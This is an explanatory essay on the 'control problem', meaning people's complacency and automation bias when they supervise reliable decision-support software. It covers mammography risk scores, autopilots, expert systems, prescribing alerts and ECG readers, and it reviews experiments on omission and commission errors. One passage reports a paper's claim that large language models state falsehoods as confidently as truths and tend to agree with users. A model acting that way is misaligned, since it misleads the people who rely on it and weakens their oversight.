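# The control problem of autonomous systems, applied to deep-learning decision support

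## What is the control problem, and which systems does it concern?

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it and then miss its failures. Breast cancer screening is a typical setting. A radiologist looks at a woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decides whether to call her back for more tests. In some screening programmes, the radiologist also sees a cancer risk score from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest), which commercial software called Transpara computes from the same images. The radiologist may disagree with the score and makes the final decision.

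The score is usually right, but low scores are much more reliable than high ones. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, a study of the program's cost-effectiveness, reports that the program is designed to give each score to roughly a tenth of examinations. A 10 therefore puts an examination in the riskiest tenth, but doesn't mean that the woman probably has cancer. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports figures from an Australian screening service. Of 7,533 women at their first screening, 798 got a 10, and the service's radiologists found 67 cancers on the images. Even if all 67 women had scored 10, more than nine in ten of the 10s would have been false alarms. If none of them had, about 99 in 100 of the lower scores would still have been correct, counting only the cancers found at that screening. A radiologist who sees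 a 2 therefore has good reason to expect a healthy breast and may be right hundreds of times in a row, but the difficulty arises when a woman with a tumour gets a 2.

Programs of this kind save labour partly by having one radiologist instead of two read a low-scoring examination, which leaves no colleague to catch a lapse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that interim results from MASAI, a Swedish trial of the same program, showed 44% less reading work.

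Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) called this failure "the control problem". They define it as the tendency of people who share control with a reliable autonomous system to grow "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident" towards its outputs. A supervisor, here, is anyone who must check a system's output and may overrule it, such as a pilot, doctor, judge or caseworker. An unduly diffident supervisor has grounds to challenge an output but hesitates to do so. They use "control" broadly, to cover both noticing and repairing faults as they happen and planning for faults that may come. They consider control effective only if the supervisor can correct or stop the system in time.

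The definition specifies a reliable system because the problem does not arise with a visibly poor one, which people watch closely. Zerilli and colleagues think the problem stops mattering in practice once a system is reliable enough, a level they call better than human. The problem therefore concerns systems that are good enough to earn trust but can still make serious mistakes.

Zerilli and colleagues divide the control problem into four parts, building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people with a monitoring job for which they are badly suited. The capacity problem is that the supervisor cannot follow what the system is doing. High-frequency trading software, for example, completes trades before anyone could read them. The attentional problem is that people cannot stay alert when very little happens, as when a driver must watch the road while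 the car steers itself. The attitudinal problem is that the supervisor trusts the system too much. Zerilli and colleagues take an example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which child-welfare caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, felt tempted to move their own estimates of risk towards the computer's. The currency problem is that skills fade through disuse, so a pilot who has relied on autopilot for years may be out of practice when it disconnects.

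These parts reinforce one another. For instance, a supervisor who cannot follow a system is more likely to overrate it. Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on the attitudinal problem. They say the same is true of most research since 1983 in human factors, the branch of psychology that studies people working with machines.

"The control problem" also has a better-known meaning. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the question of how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent or, more broadly, how to make sure that an AI system turns out to be good for people. That meaning concerns what a highly capable machine might do, whereas Zerilli and colleagues are concerned with a human lapse that even a fairly simple program can cause. From here on, the term refers only to this lapse.

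### Rules that people write and weights that a computer fits

A decision support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, alert or classification for a decision that the person formally makes. Examples include Transpara and programs that estimate for a judge how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. An autopilot is not one, because it acts on the aircraft directly. This distinction matters because much of the older research on the control problem comes from cockpits and control rooms.

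In an expert system, people have written the knowledge down as rules or as tables that link findings to conclusions. For example, a rule for mammograms might recommend calling the woman back if the image shows five or more specks of calcium within a centimetre of each other and the previous image shows none in that place. A radiologist who doubts the recommendation can count the specks and check the earlier image. The radiologist can also question the rule itself, since somebody chose the number five and could be asked why, and can see from the wording that the rule does not cover lumps.

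In machine learning, programmers supply examples with known answers and a procedure for finding a pattern in them, instead of writing the rules themselves. Transpara, a program built this way, is a classifier, meaning that it sorts cases into categories. Version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study of the program in use.

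An image enters the program as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The program multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple adjustment to the sums. It puts the results through further rounds of the same arithmetic until it produces a single number. At first the weights are arbitrary and the output is useless. The training procedure compares the output with the known answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of examples, until the program gives high numbers to most of the cancers and low numbers to most of the healthy breasts.

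Each round of arithmetic is a layer, and a program with this structure is called a neural network, after its loose resemblance to nerve cells. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers, which commonly have millions of weights. Nobody chose these weights individually, and a radiologist could not learn from reading them whether five specks matter, or even whether any do.

Deep learning needs a great many examples, which "big data" can supply. The term loosely refers to datasets too large for people to go through by hand. Breast screening produces such datasets as a by-product. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* notes that screening programmes have accumulated large numbers of digital images for which the radiologist's assessment is on record.

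Real products mix the two approaches. Transpara marks suspicious regions on the image and gives each a score up to 100. In version 1.7, any region scoring 60 or above gives the whole examination a 10. That last step is a rule as easy to read as the one about specks, but the region scores it uses come from the fitted weights. The mark shows a radiologist where to look, but not why the region scored 70 instead of 40.

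Not every system that learns from data uses deep learning. Zerilli and colleagues note that tools for predicting reoffending often rely on logistic regression, an older statistical method. Logistic regression also fits weights to past cases, but often so few weights that they would fit on one sheet of paper. Several examples cited in debates about "algorithms" in courts and welfare offices are of this kind, so they are poor evidence about neural networks.

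In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 medical devices using AI or machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most of these devices therefore have little trial evidence on how patients fare when a doctor works with them.

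### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation complacency means trusting an automated system so much that one checks it less than its actual failure rate warrants. A radiologist who spends less time on low-scoring images is not necessarily complacent, since the score is meant to save some effort. To call this complacency, one has to know how often the low scores are wrong and how much checking that would justify. Zerilli and colleagues concede that their account does not say what level of dependence is healthy. They call this the measurement problem and leave it to separate research.

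Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)'s similar definition adds that the person discounts contradictory information. Automation bias thus concerns what carries weight in a decision, whereas complacency concerns how closely someone looks. Researchers long treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single model for both. In practice, it can be hard to tell which one led a doctor to accept a wrong score. Either one weakens control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

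*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two forms of the resulting errors. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, the radiologist sees a 2, looks at the image quickly and misses the tumour. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite contrary information. For example, the radiologist sees a 10 and calls back a healthy woman although nothing on the image looked suspicious.

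Radiologists also miss tumours and call back healthy women when they work without a computer, so an error made while using a machine is not necessarily caused by it. For omission errors, Skitka addressed this by giving the same events to people with and without an automated aid and comparing how many each group missed. Commission errors cannot be compared this way, because someone without an aid has no wrong advice to follow. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among people reading pathology images, uses a measure from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. Each person judges a case alone, sees the system's advice, then judges again. If the judgement was right before the advice and wrong after it, the case is a negative consultation. This ties the error to the advice much more closely than a count of mistakes does, but it requires people to commit to a judgement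 before they see the system's output, which not every workplace asks of them.

### Old lessons or a new difficulty

Does what human-factors researchers learned about supervising autopilots, control rooms and hand-written rules hold for deep-learning systems as well?

Zerilli and colleagues did not think that the control problem necessarily had distinctive features in machine learning. They wrote about machine learning because people introducing the new systems might ignore lessons from elsewhere. An institution can become complacent about any tool that has been around for long enough. One of their examples, which does not involve neural networks, is a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C., that was used for 14 years from 2004 before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attributed the delay to a long-held assumption that the system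 had been rigorously validated.

Their claim is weaker than it may sound. They say that the problem need not be different, which allows that it might be. They also see no reason to think machine learning *less* likely to induce complacency, which leaves open that it is more likely to. They grant that even a proficient technician would be reluctant to try to understand how a neural network arrives at its outputs, but they doubt that this opacity makes as much difference as the capacity problem seems to imply.

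On the rival view, systems that learn from data take away things a supervisor used to rely on, such as a readable rule or some idea of which cases the system was built for. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which partly supports this view, complacency can occur with any decision support, but the particular weaknesses of machine learning may make it worse. When a usually reliable system is given a patient unlike those in its training data, it may show no sign of trouble and return a low risk of malignancy with its usual confidence. The new element is that this failure looks exactly like a correct result. A busy clinician who has seen many such results turn out correct then accepts this one out of ordinary complacency and stops considering other diagnoses.

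Others go further, mostly with newer systems in mind. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that large language models, the deep networks behind chatbots, raise concerns of their own because they state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths and tend to agree with the user. In August 2026 the FDA opened a consultation on medical devices that use generative AI, which it thinks may pose unique risks. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions two reasons: such devices are non-deterministic, so the same input can give different outputs, and they may keep changing after deployment. Either would make a supervisor's experience of the system a worse guide to its next answer. But the FDA is comparing these devices with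 earlier AI devices as well as with traditional software, so its argument distinguishes chatbots from mammogram classifiers without showing that mammogram classifiers differ from expert systems.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an alert, suitably sceptical supervisor with enough time would catch a deep-learning system's mistakes about as well as an expert system's. If so, the weak point is human attention and trust, and decades of research on both still apply largely unchanged. If the supervisor would still miss the mistakes because the output offers nothing to check, keeping supervisors alert will not be enough. The cleanest test would give the same people the same cases with both kinds of system, at equal error rates, and count the errors they miss.

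## Why do people supervise reliable machines badly?

Psychologists first studied the problem in people who had to watch for rare signals. In a test by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They noticed fewer of the jumps as the watch went on. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from vigilance studies like this one that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Strauch (2017), in a tribute with the same title, describes the finding more mildly, as a decline in the quality of watching after about 30 minutes. The milder wording is safer, since someone who notices fewer signals still notices some.

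Pilots and plant operators have a harder job than Mackworth's volunteers. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, pointed out that monitoring a real system often requires combining several readings. In their example, an aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons of fuel an hour. It needs 50 gallons to get there and has 40. Each reading may look normal by itself, and the pilot sees the danger only by combining them. Wiener and Curry did not know whether people also get worse at this kind of monitoring over time and listed it as a question for research.

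### Steering, watching and flying

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people notice faults sooner when they do the work by hand or when they only watch. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, describe an experiment by Young in which watchers took two to five times as long to notice a fault as people who were steering. In another, by Ephrath, the watchers were quicker and missed fewer faults, which Ephrath attributed largely to the effort of steering.

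Wickens and Kessel ran their own test with five student pilots. Each student sometimes used a hand control to keep a cursor on a moving target and sometimes watched a simulated autopilot do it. From time to time the computer changed how the cursor responded to the control, and the student had six seconds to report the change by pulling a trigger. All five were quicker when steering, though on average slightly less accurate. Wickens and Kessel thought they were quicker because they could feel their own hand adjusting to the fault, which they could not do when they were only watching the screen.

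Five people is a small sample, and detecting faults faster but less accurately is not clearly better. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested 18 people, who detected faults both faster and more accurately when steering than when watching. Practice at steering also made people better at watching, but the reverse was not true. This transfer of skill matters more for decision support than the advantage of touch, because a radiologist has no control stick through which to feel a fault, but may judge a risk score better after reading many mammograms without such scores.

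Wiener and Curry collected cases from cockpits. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines jet was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew left the flying to the autopilot while they tried to fix the bulb. The autopilot disengaged without their noticing, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral and crashed in the Everglades. The crew had a full set of instruments, an altitude warning chime had sounded, and a radar operator who saw the descent had asked them an ambiguous question. In another case, an airliner's autopilot disengaged over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

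These cases led Wiener and Curry to suggest that a device of intermediate reliability may be "quite insidious", because it seems highly reliable and leaves the operator unready when it fails. Operators expect an unreliable device to fail, so they become good at handling its failures, and a very reliable device seldom needs their help. Wiener and Curry called this suggestion plausible but had no measurements to support it. They did not oppose automation in general. Pilots often denounced the ground proximity alarm for its false warnings, but crashes into terrain had fallen dramatically since its introduction in 1974.

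### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge turned such observations into a general argument, mainly about industrial plants. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Her argument begins with designers who consider the human operator unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system by automating whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The operator must also watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

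Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching one may have poor timing and rusty knowledge of the plant. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The job also calls for more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which their successors would never acquire.

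Wiener and Curry had some evidence from airlines that pilots lose flying skill on automated aircraft. One training manager wrote that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on a highly automated airliner. When they moved to an older type of aircraft to train as captains, the airline had to double their en-route training. But this was a manager's impression, and Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill.

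Watching the machine is no easier than taking over from it. People cannot watch a quiet display for long, so Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not watch closely if the equipment has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers may require operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

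Bainbridge's most serious irony applies even to a fully alert supervisor. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". If the decisions can be "fully specified", she argued, a computer can make them faster than a person, taking more factors into account and applying more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is a poor standard for accepting or rejecting them.

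The argument works best for fast control, where the supervisor has no time to repeat the machine's reasoning. A radiologist with a minute to spare can check a written rule such as the one about specks of calcium. The part about judgement is also incomplete, because a machine that is better on average may still be worse on some cases, including some that people find easy. A supervisor who can recognise those cases may still have a role. The premise that the decisions can be fully specified also fits an expert system better than a neural network.

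Bainbridge therefore set two requirements for design. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them at a rate, and by methods and criteria, that the person can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace its steps to find where the disagreement starts. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a controller keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak, the operator will not see the water level fall until the valve can open no further. The autopilots in Wiener and Curry's cases did not meet this second requirement, because they disengaged so gently that the crews did not notice.

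### Two experiments with imperfect aids

Bainbridge argued mostly from principle and from other people's studies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the share it caught stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

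After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than the people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so the result is about consistency at least as much as high reliability. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught the malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Boredom alone therefore seems a poor explanation, since participants could watch a display for half an hour but did so less well when other work competed for their attention.

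Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid. According to Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events in a little over an hour. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students with the aid knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

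| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | none to follow | 3.92 |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed about two in five of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed hardly any. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and only one student followed none of them.

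Over all 100 events, the students with the aid got about five more right than those without it. They gained about 11 right responses where the aid worked and lost about six where it failed. A student who only obeyed the aid would have got 88 events right. The students who had it averaged 88.67, so their supervision added almost nothing to the machine's own performance. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the loss where the aid failed as an alarming sign about modern cockpit design. The published abstract also emphasises that people without the aid did better, which is true only of those events.

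The experiment is limited as evidence about professionals. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and the aid went wrong 12 times in an hour, far more often than an airline would accept. But both groups faced the same events, so the extra misses must come from having the aid.

### Where the attention goes

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey give attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. People have limited attention, and a machine that is usually right gives them a good reason to direct it elsewhere. Each hour without trouble seems to confirm that choice. They may then give little attention to evidence against the machine's advice, even when it is in plain view. Even people who look at the evidence may not take it in, like the operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

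This account explains why the effect disappeared in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment when participants had nothing else to do. It also suggests that ignorance or lack of skill is not the whole cause. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners, and they concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. A plausible reason is that when people practice with a reliable machine, checking it usually turns out to be unnecessary.

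They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A second experiment in Skitka's report, which used the same simulator with 144 students working alone or in pairs, partly supports this. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one or adding a second crew member. But students taught about the two kinds of error made fewer commission errors, following 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 after ordinary training. They made as many omission errors as everyone else, missing events that the aid did not announce. This may be because an instruction reminds people who know about the problem to check it, while they get no such reminder when the aid gives no instruction.

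### When is it a mistake to check rarely?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people monitor machines, objected to how researchers had used the word "complacency". If a machine rarely fails and the supervisor has other work, checking it rarely may be the best use of the supervisor's attention. Suppose a check takes one minute and always reveals a failure, and an unnoticed failure does as much damage as losing 500 minutes of work. If the machine fails once in 100 outputs, the supervisor spends 100 minutes on checks for each failure caught and saves 500. If it fails once in 1,000 outputs, the supervisor spends 1,000 minutes to save 500. In general, a check is worth making only if the probability of a failure, multiplied by the damage it would do in minutes of lost work, exceeds the minutes the check takes.

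A supervisor who checks as often as this reasoning recommends will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki argued that to prove it, an experimenter must work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that the person looked less often. Zerilli and colleagues left this measurement problem to others. It is a serious difficulty for the 1993 experiment, whose participants also had to steer and manage fuel. The people with a steady routine caught fewer malfunctions, but that does not show that they looked less often than they should have.

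Skitka's first experiment holds up better. The students without the aid watched the same gauges and map, steered about as well as the others, and did not report making more effort. Any attention the aid saved therefore neither improved steering significantly nor made the session easier. Obeying wrong instructions is especially hard to defend as efficient, because an instruction about a gauge told the student which gauge to look at, and one glance would have exposed the mistake. Afterwards the students estimated on average that about 82% of the aid's instructions had been correct, when the true figure was 94%. Believing that nearly one instruction in five was wrong should have been reason enough to glance at the gauge. Students with nothing at stake may have had little reason to do even that, but pilots and radiologists do have something at stake.

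Moray and Inagaki's objection concerns whether the supervisor is at fault, but an organisation also has to care how many failures get past both the machine and the person. A supervisor who rarely checks is not much of a safeguard, even if checking rarely is the right choice. Students in Skitka's study missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events without the aid and 2.44 with it, so anyone who assumed they would stay equally watchful with the aid would have underestimated their misses by a factor of more than 13.

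## How well did people supervise hand-programmed expert systems?

The students in Skitka's experiments could see that the aid was wrong, but not how it had arrived at its instructions. With an expert system, a doctor who doubted the advice could in principle look up the reason for it. If supervision fails mainly because people cannot see how a machine reaches its conclusions, it should have worked better with expert systems. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

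### How MYCIN got from findings to a conclusion

MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, gave advice on treating bacterial infections. Most of its knowledge consisted of if-then rules from specialists. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce part of a consultation about a bacterium from a patient's blood.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal, which was to name the bacterium. Rule 3 could do that once the program knew the bacterium's family, and Rule 37 could supply the family. Rule 37 applies if the bacterium tests negative on the Gram stain (a standard dye test), is rod-shaped and can grow with or without oxygen, and if the patient caught the infection outside hospital. The rule then gives "strongly suggestive evidence" that the bacterium is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN recorded the strength of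 this evidence as 0.8, where 1 means certainty.

The program had already settled the first three conditions, so it prompted the doctor for the fourth. If the doctor replied that the patient fell ill at home, Rule 37 would apply and support the conclusion that the bacterium belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. The support would be somewhat weaker than 0.8, because MYCIN had assigned a certainty of only 0.8 to the bacterium being able to grow both with and without oxygen. Rule 3 would then compare the bacterium with the members of that family and suggest those that matched.

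Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed Rule 37 in English, with the three conditions it had settled and the one it was asking about. Typing WHY again brought up Rule 3, which showed why MYCIN needed the family. The doctor could also type HOW to see where an earlier finding came from. For the oxygen finding, MYCIN cited Rule 27. For the Gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

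A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could therefore find the step where the disagreement began, as Bainbridge wanted for any computer whose decisions a person must monitor. But the explanations cited the rules without justifying them. The WHY command gave the figure of 0.8 but no medical reason for it, and researchers who later used MYCIN for teaching were surprised at how little its explanations helped students. At first the program also chose drugs with ordinary computer code, which it could not explain in the same way. MYCIN never went into routine use, so it shows what a supervisor of an expert system could check, but not whether busy doctors would have checked it.

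### Programs that added up scores

Many expert systems did not use strict rules. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program that suggested diagnoses, linked findings to diseases using five-point scores that people chose by judgement. QMR grew out of an earlier program, INTERNIST-1. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes that program in enough detail for readers to follow its arithmetic.

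For each disease, INTERNIST-1 stored a list of findings, with numerical ratings of how strongly each one suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. The program converted these ratings into points. If a patient has jaundice, spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and a tender upper right abdomen, these findings add 4, 10 and 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking. Most patients with the disease have a fever, so the program subtracts 15 points if this patient has none. It subtracts another 6 if the patient has a minor finding that the disease does not explain, which leaves a score of 3. The program calculated a score this way for every disease that could explain at least one of the findings, then compared the scores.

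Anyone could look up these numbers and dispute them. But INTERNIST-1's knowledge base covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and a doctor trying to find out why one disease had scored higher than another might have to go through dozens of ratings. Miller and colleagues did not consider the program reliable enough for clinical use, and they wanted it to be able to explain its reasoning, among other improvements.

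Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested QMR and a rival called ILIAD, which gave each possible diagnosis an estimated probability. The 216 participants, recruited at three American medical centres, were divided equally among senior doctors, residents (doctors training in a specialty) and final-year medical students. Each participant worked through nine difficult cases from a set of 36 based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, consulted one of the programs, and then made a new list.

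Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before using the program and in 45.4% afterward. This modest gain is the net result of changes in both directions. Participants added the correct diagnosis after using the program in 12.0% of cases, which Friedman and colleagues call positive consultations, and dropped it in 6.0%, which were negative consultations. Of the 764 cases in which participants started with the correct diagnosis, they dropped it in 117, or about 15%.

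The 117 negative consultations were not necessarily all cases of automation bias. Friedman and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the cases without a program, and people sometimes abandon a right answer on their own. The counts also do not show what the program had suggested in each case. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a later review, cites a 6% figure, apparently this one, as the share of cases in which clinicians gave up correct decisions to follow a computer's erroneous advice, but the counts do not establish this. They may also leave out some harm, since a participant who started with a wrong diagnosis and stopped looking because the program agreed with it would not count as a negative consultation.

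These participants' task also differed from the usual one of supervising a reliable machine. The cases were hard, most of their own first lists were wrong, and they had little experience of the program, so they had good reason to give its suggestions some weight.

### Warnings about prescriptions

Prescribing software gives simpler advice. When a doctor enters a medicine, the program displays an alert if it finds a known danger, such as a clash with another drug the patient takes. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested how 120 Australian medical students in their final two years dealt with such alerts, some of which were wrong.

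Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients from a list of requested medicines. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out. For three patients, the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For another three, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. Every alert described the supposed problem and gave direct access to a standard drug handbook. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always check them against the handbook, and that the handbook was right if the two disagreed.

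| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a particular safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students a lot. But when the software failed to flag the danger, students missed it far more often than when they had no alerts at all. They also obeyed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts. The second row of the table gives a baseline for commission errors, which Skitka's experiment could not provide. Students seldom left out the safe medicine when there was no alert about it, so the false alert caused most of the commission errors.

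The rise in omission errors is harder to interpret because whenever the software missed a danger, it also raised a false alert about another medicine on the same list. Some students may have thought the alert had identified the problem and stopped looking. Software that gave no alert at all might have misled fewer of them.

Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students during some cases and made others more complicated, with eight medicines instead of three. Neither change had a significant effect on the errors, so the students did not simply lack time or concentration. This seems to conflict with Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, in which complacency disappeared when people had only one task, perhaps because checking a prescription takes effort even for someone with nothing else to do. Without alerts, the students missed about half of the dangerous medicines, whereas Skitka's students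 without an aid missed hardly any of the events they could read off a gauge.

For the same reason, the software was still useful despite over-reliance. If students always behaved as they did here, software that flagged more than about 41% of dangerous medicines would reduce the number they missed. A real program would probably flag far more than that. The calculation leaves out the safe medicines that patients would go without because of false alerts.

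Lyell and colleagues wrote the alerts themselves and decided when each would appear, so no working expert system produced the mistakes. But the students saw the kind of output such a system gives, including a stated reason they could look up.

### Computer readings of the heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a repeating pattern of waves. Traditional ECG programs measure the waves and apply criteria that people have chosen. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a program that reports first-degree heart block, a delay in the signal that makes the heart beat, whenever a particular interval is longer than 200 milliseconds. Macfarlane and Kennedy (2023) explain in *History of Automated Electrocardiogram Interpretation* that other programs calculate probabilities.

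*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence from everyday practice. Both disorders disturb the rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, and doctors treat both disorders with anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding. In the first half of 2016, the ECG program at 31 Swedish primary care centres reported one of the disorders in 988 patients. Experts re-read all the recordings and found that 89 of the patients (9%) had neither.

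The records contained the primary care doctor's own reading for 77 of the 89 mistaken computer readings. The doctor corrected the computer in 41 of these cases and accepted its mistake in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, although Lindow and colleagues found no major bleeding in their records.

The doctors could see the recordings, but some of the program's mistakes were hard to spot. Atrial fibrillation makes the heartbeat irregular, but so do the extra beats that many healthy people have, which accounted for about half of the program's errors. To tell them apart, doctors have to look for small waves that are absent in atrial fibrillation. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. Two earlier hospital studies that Lindow and colleagues cite found that doctors corrected 76% and 85% of such errors, compared with 53% in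 Sweden. Some of the uncorrected errors may therefore reflect weak ECG skills more than excessive trust. The two can't be separated using the Swedish figures, because nobody knows how these doctors would have read the same recordings without a computer.

Tsai and colleagues made that comparison in a 2003 trial, which Lindow and colleagues summarise. Residents in internal medicine read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. When the computer's interpretation was right, they read 68% of the ECGs correctly with it and 53% without it. When it was wrong, they read 48% correctly with it and 57% without it. This nine-point drop is evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, but it is much smaller than the effects in Lyell's experiment. Correct advice added 15 points, so the residents would have gained overall from any program that was right more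 than about three times in eight.

A false computer reading can also worsen a doctor's decision without changing how the doctor interprets the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents the same case and ECG. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, while others carried no reading. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of the residents with the false reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who independently thought the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those with the false reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it, perhaps because the reading made them more confident in their own view.

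The experiment used a single ECG, so the size of the effect could be specific to that ECG. It still shows a weakness in studies that only ask doctors for a diagnosis. Counting negative consultations, as Friedman's study did, would have revealed no problem with most of these residents, because their interpretation did not change.

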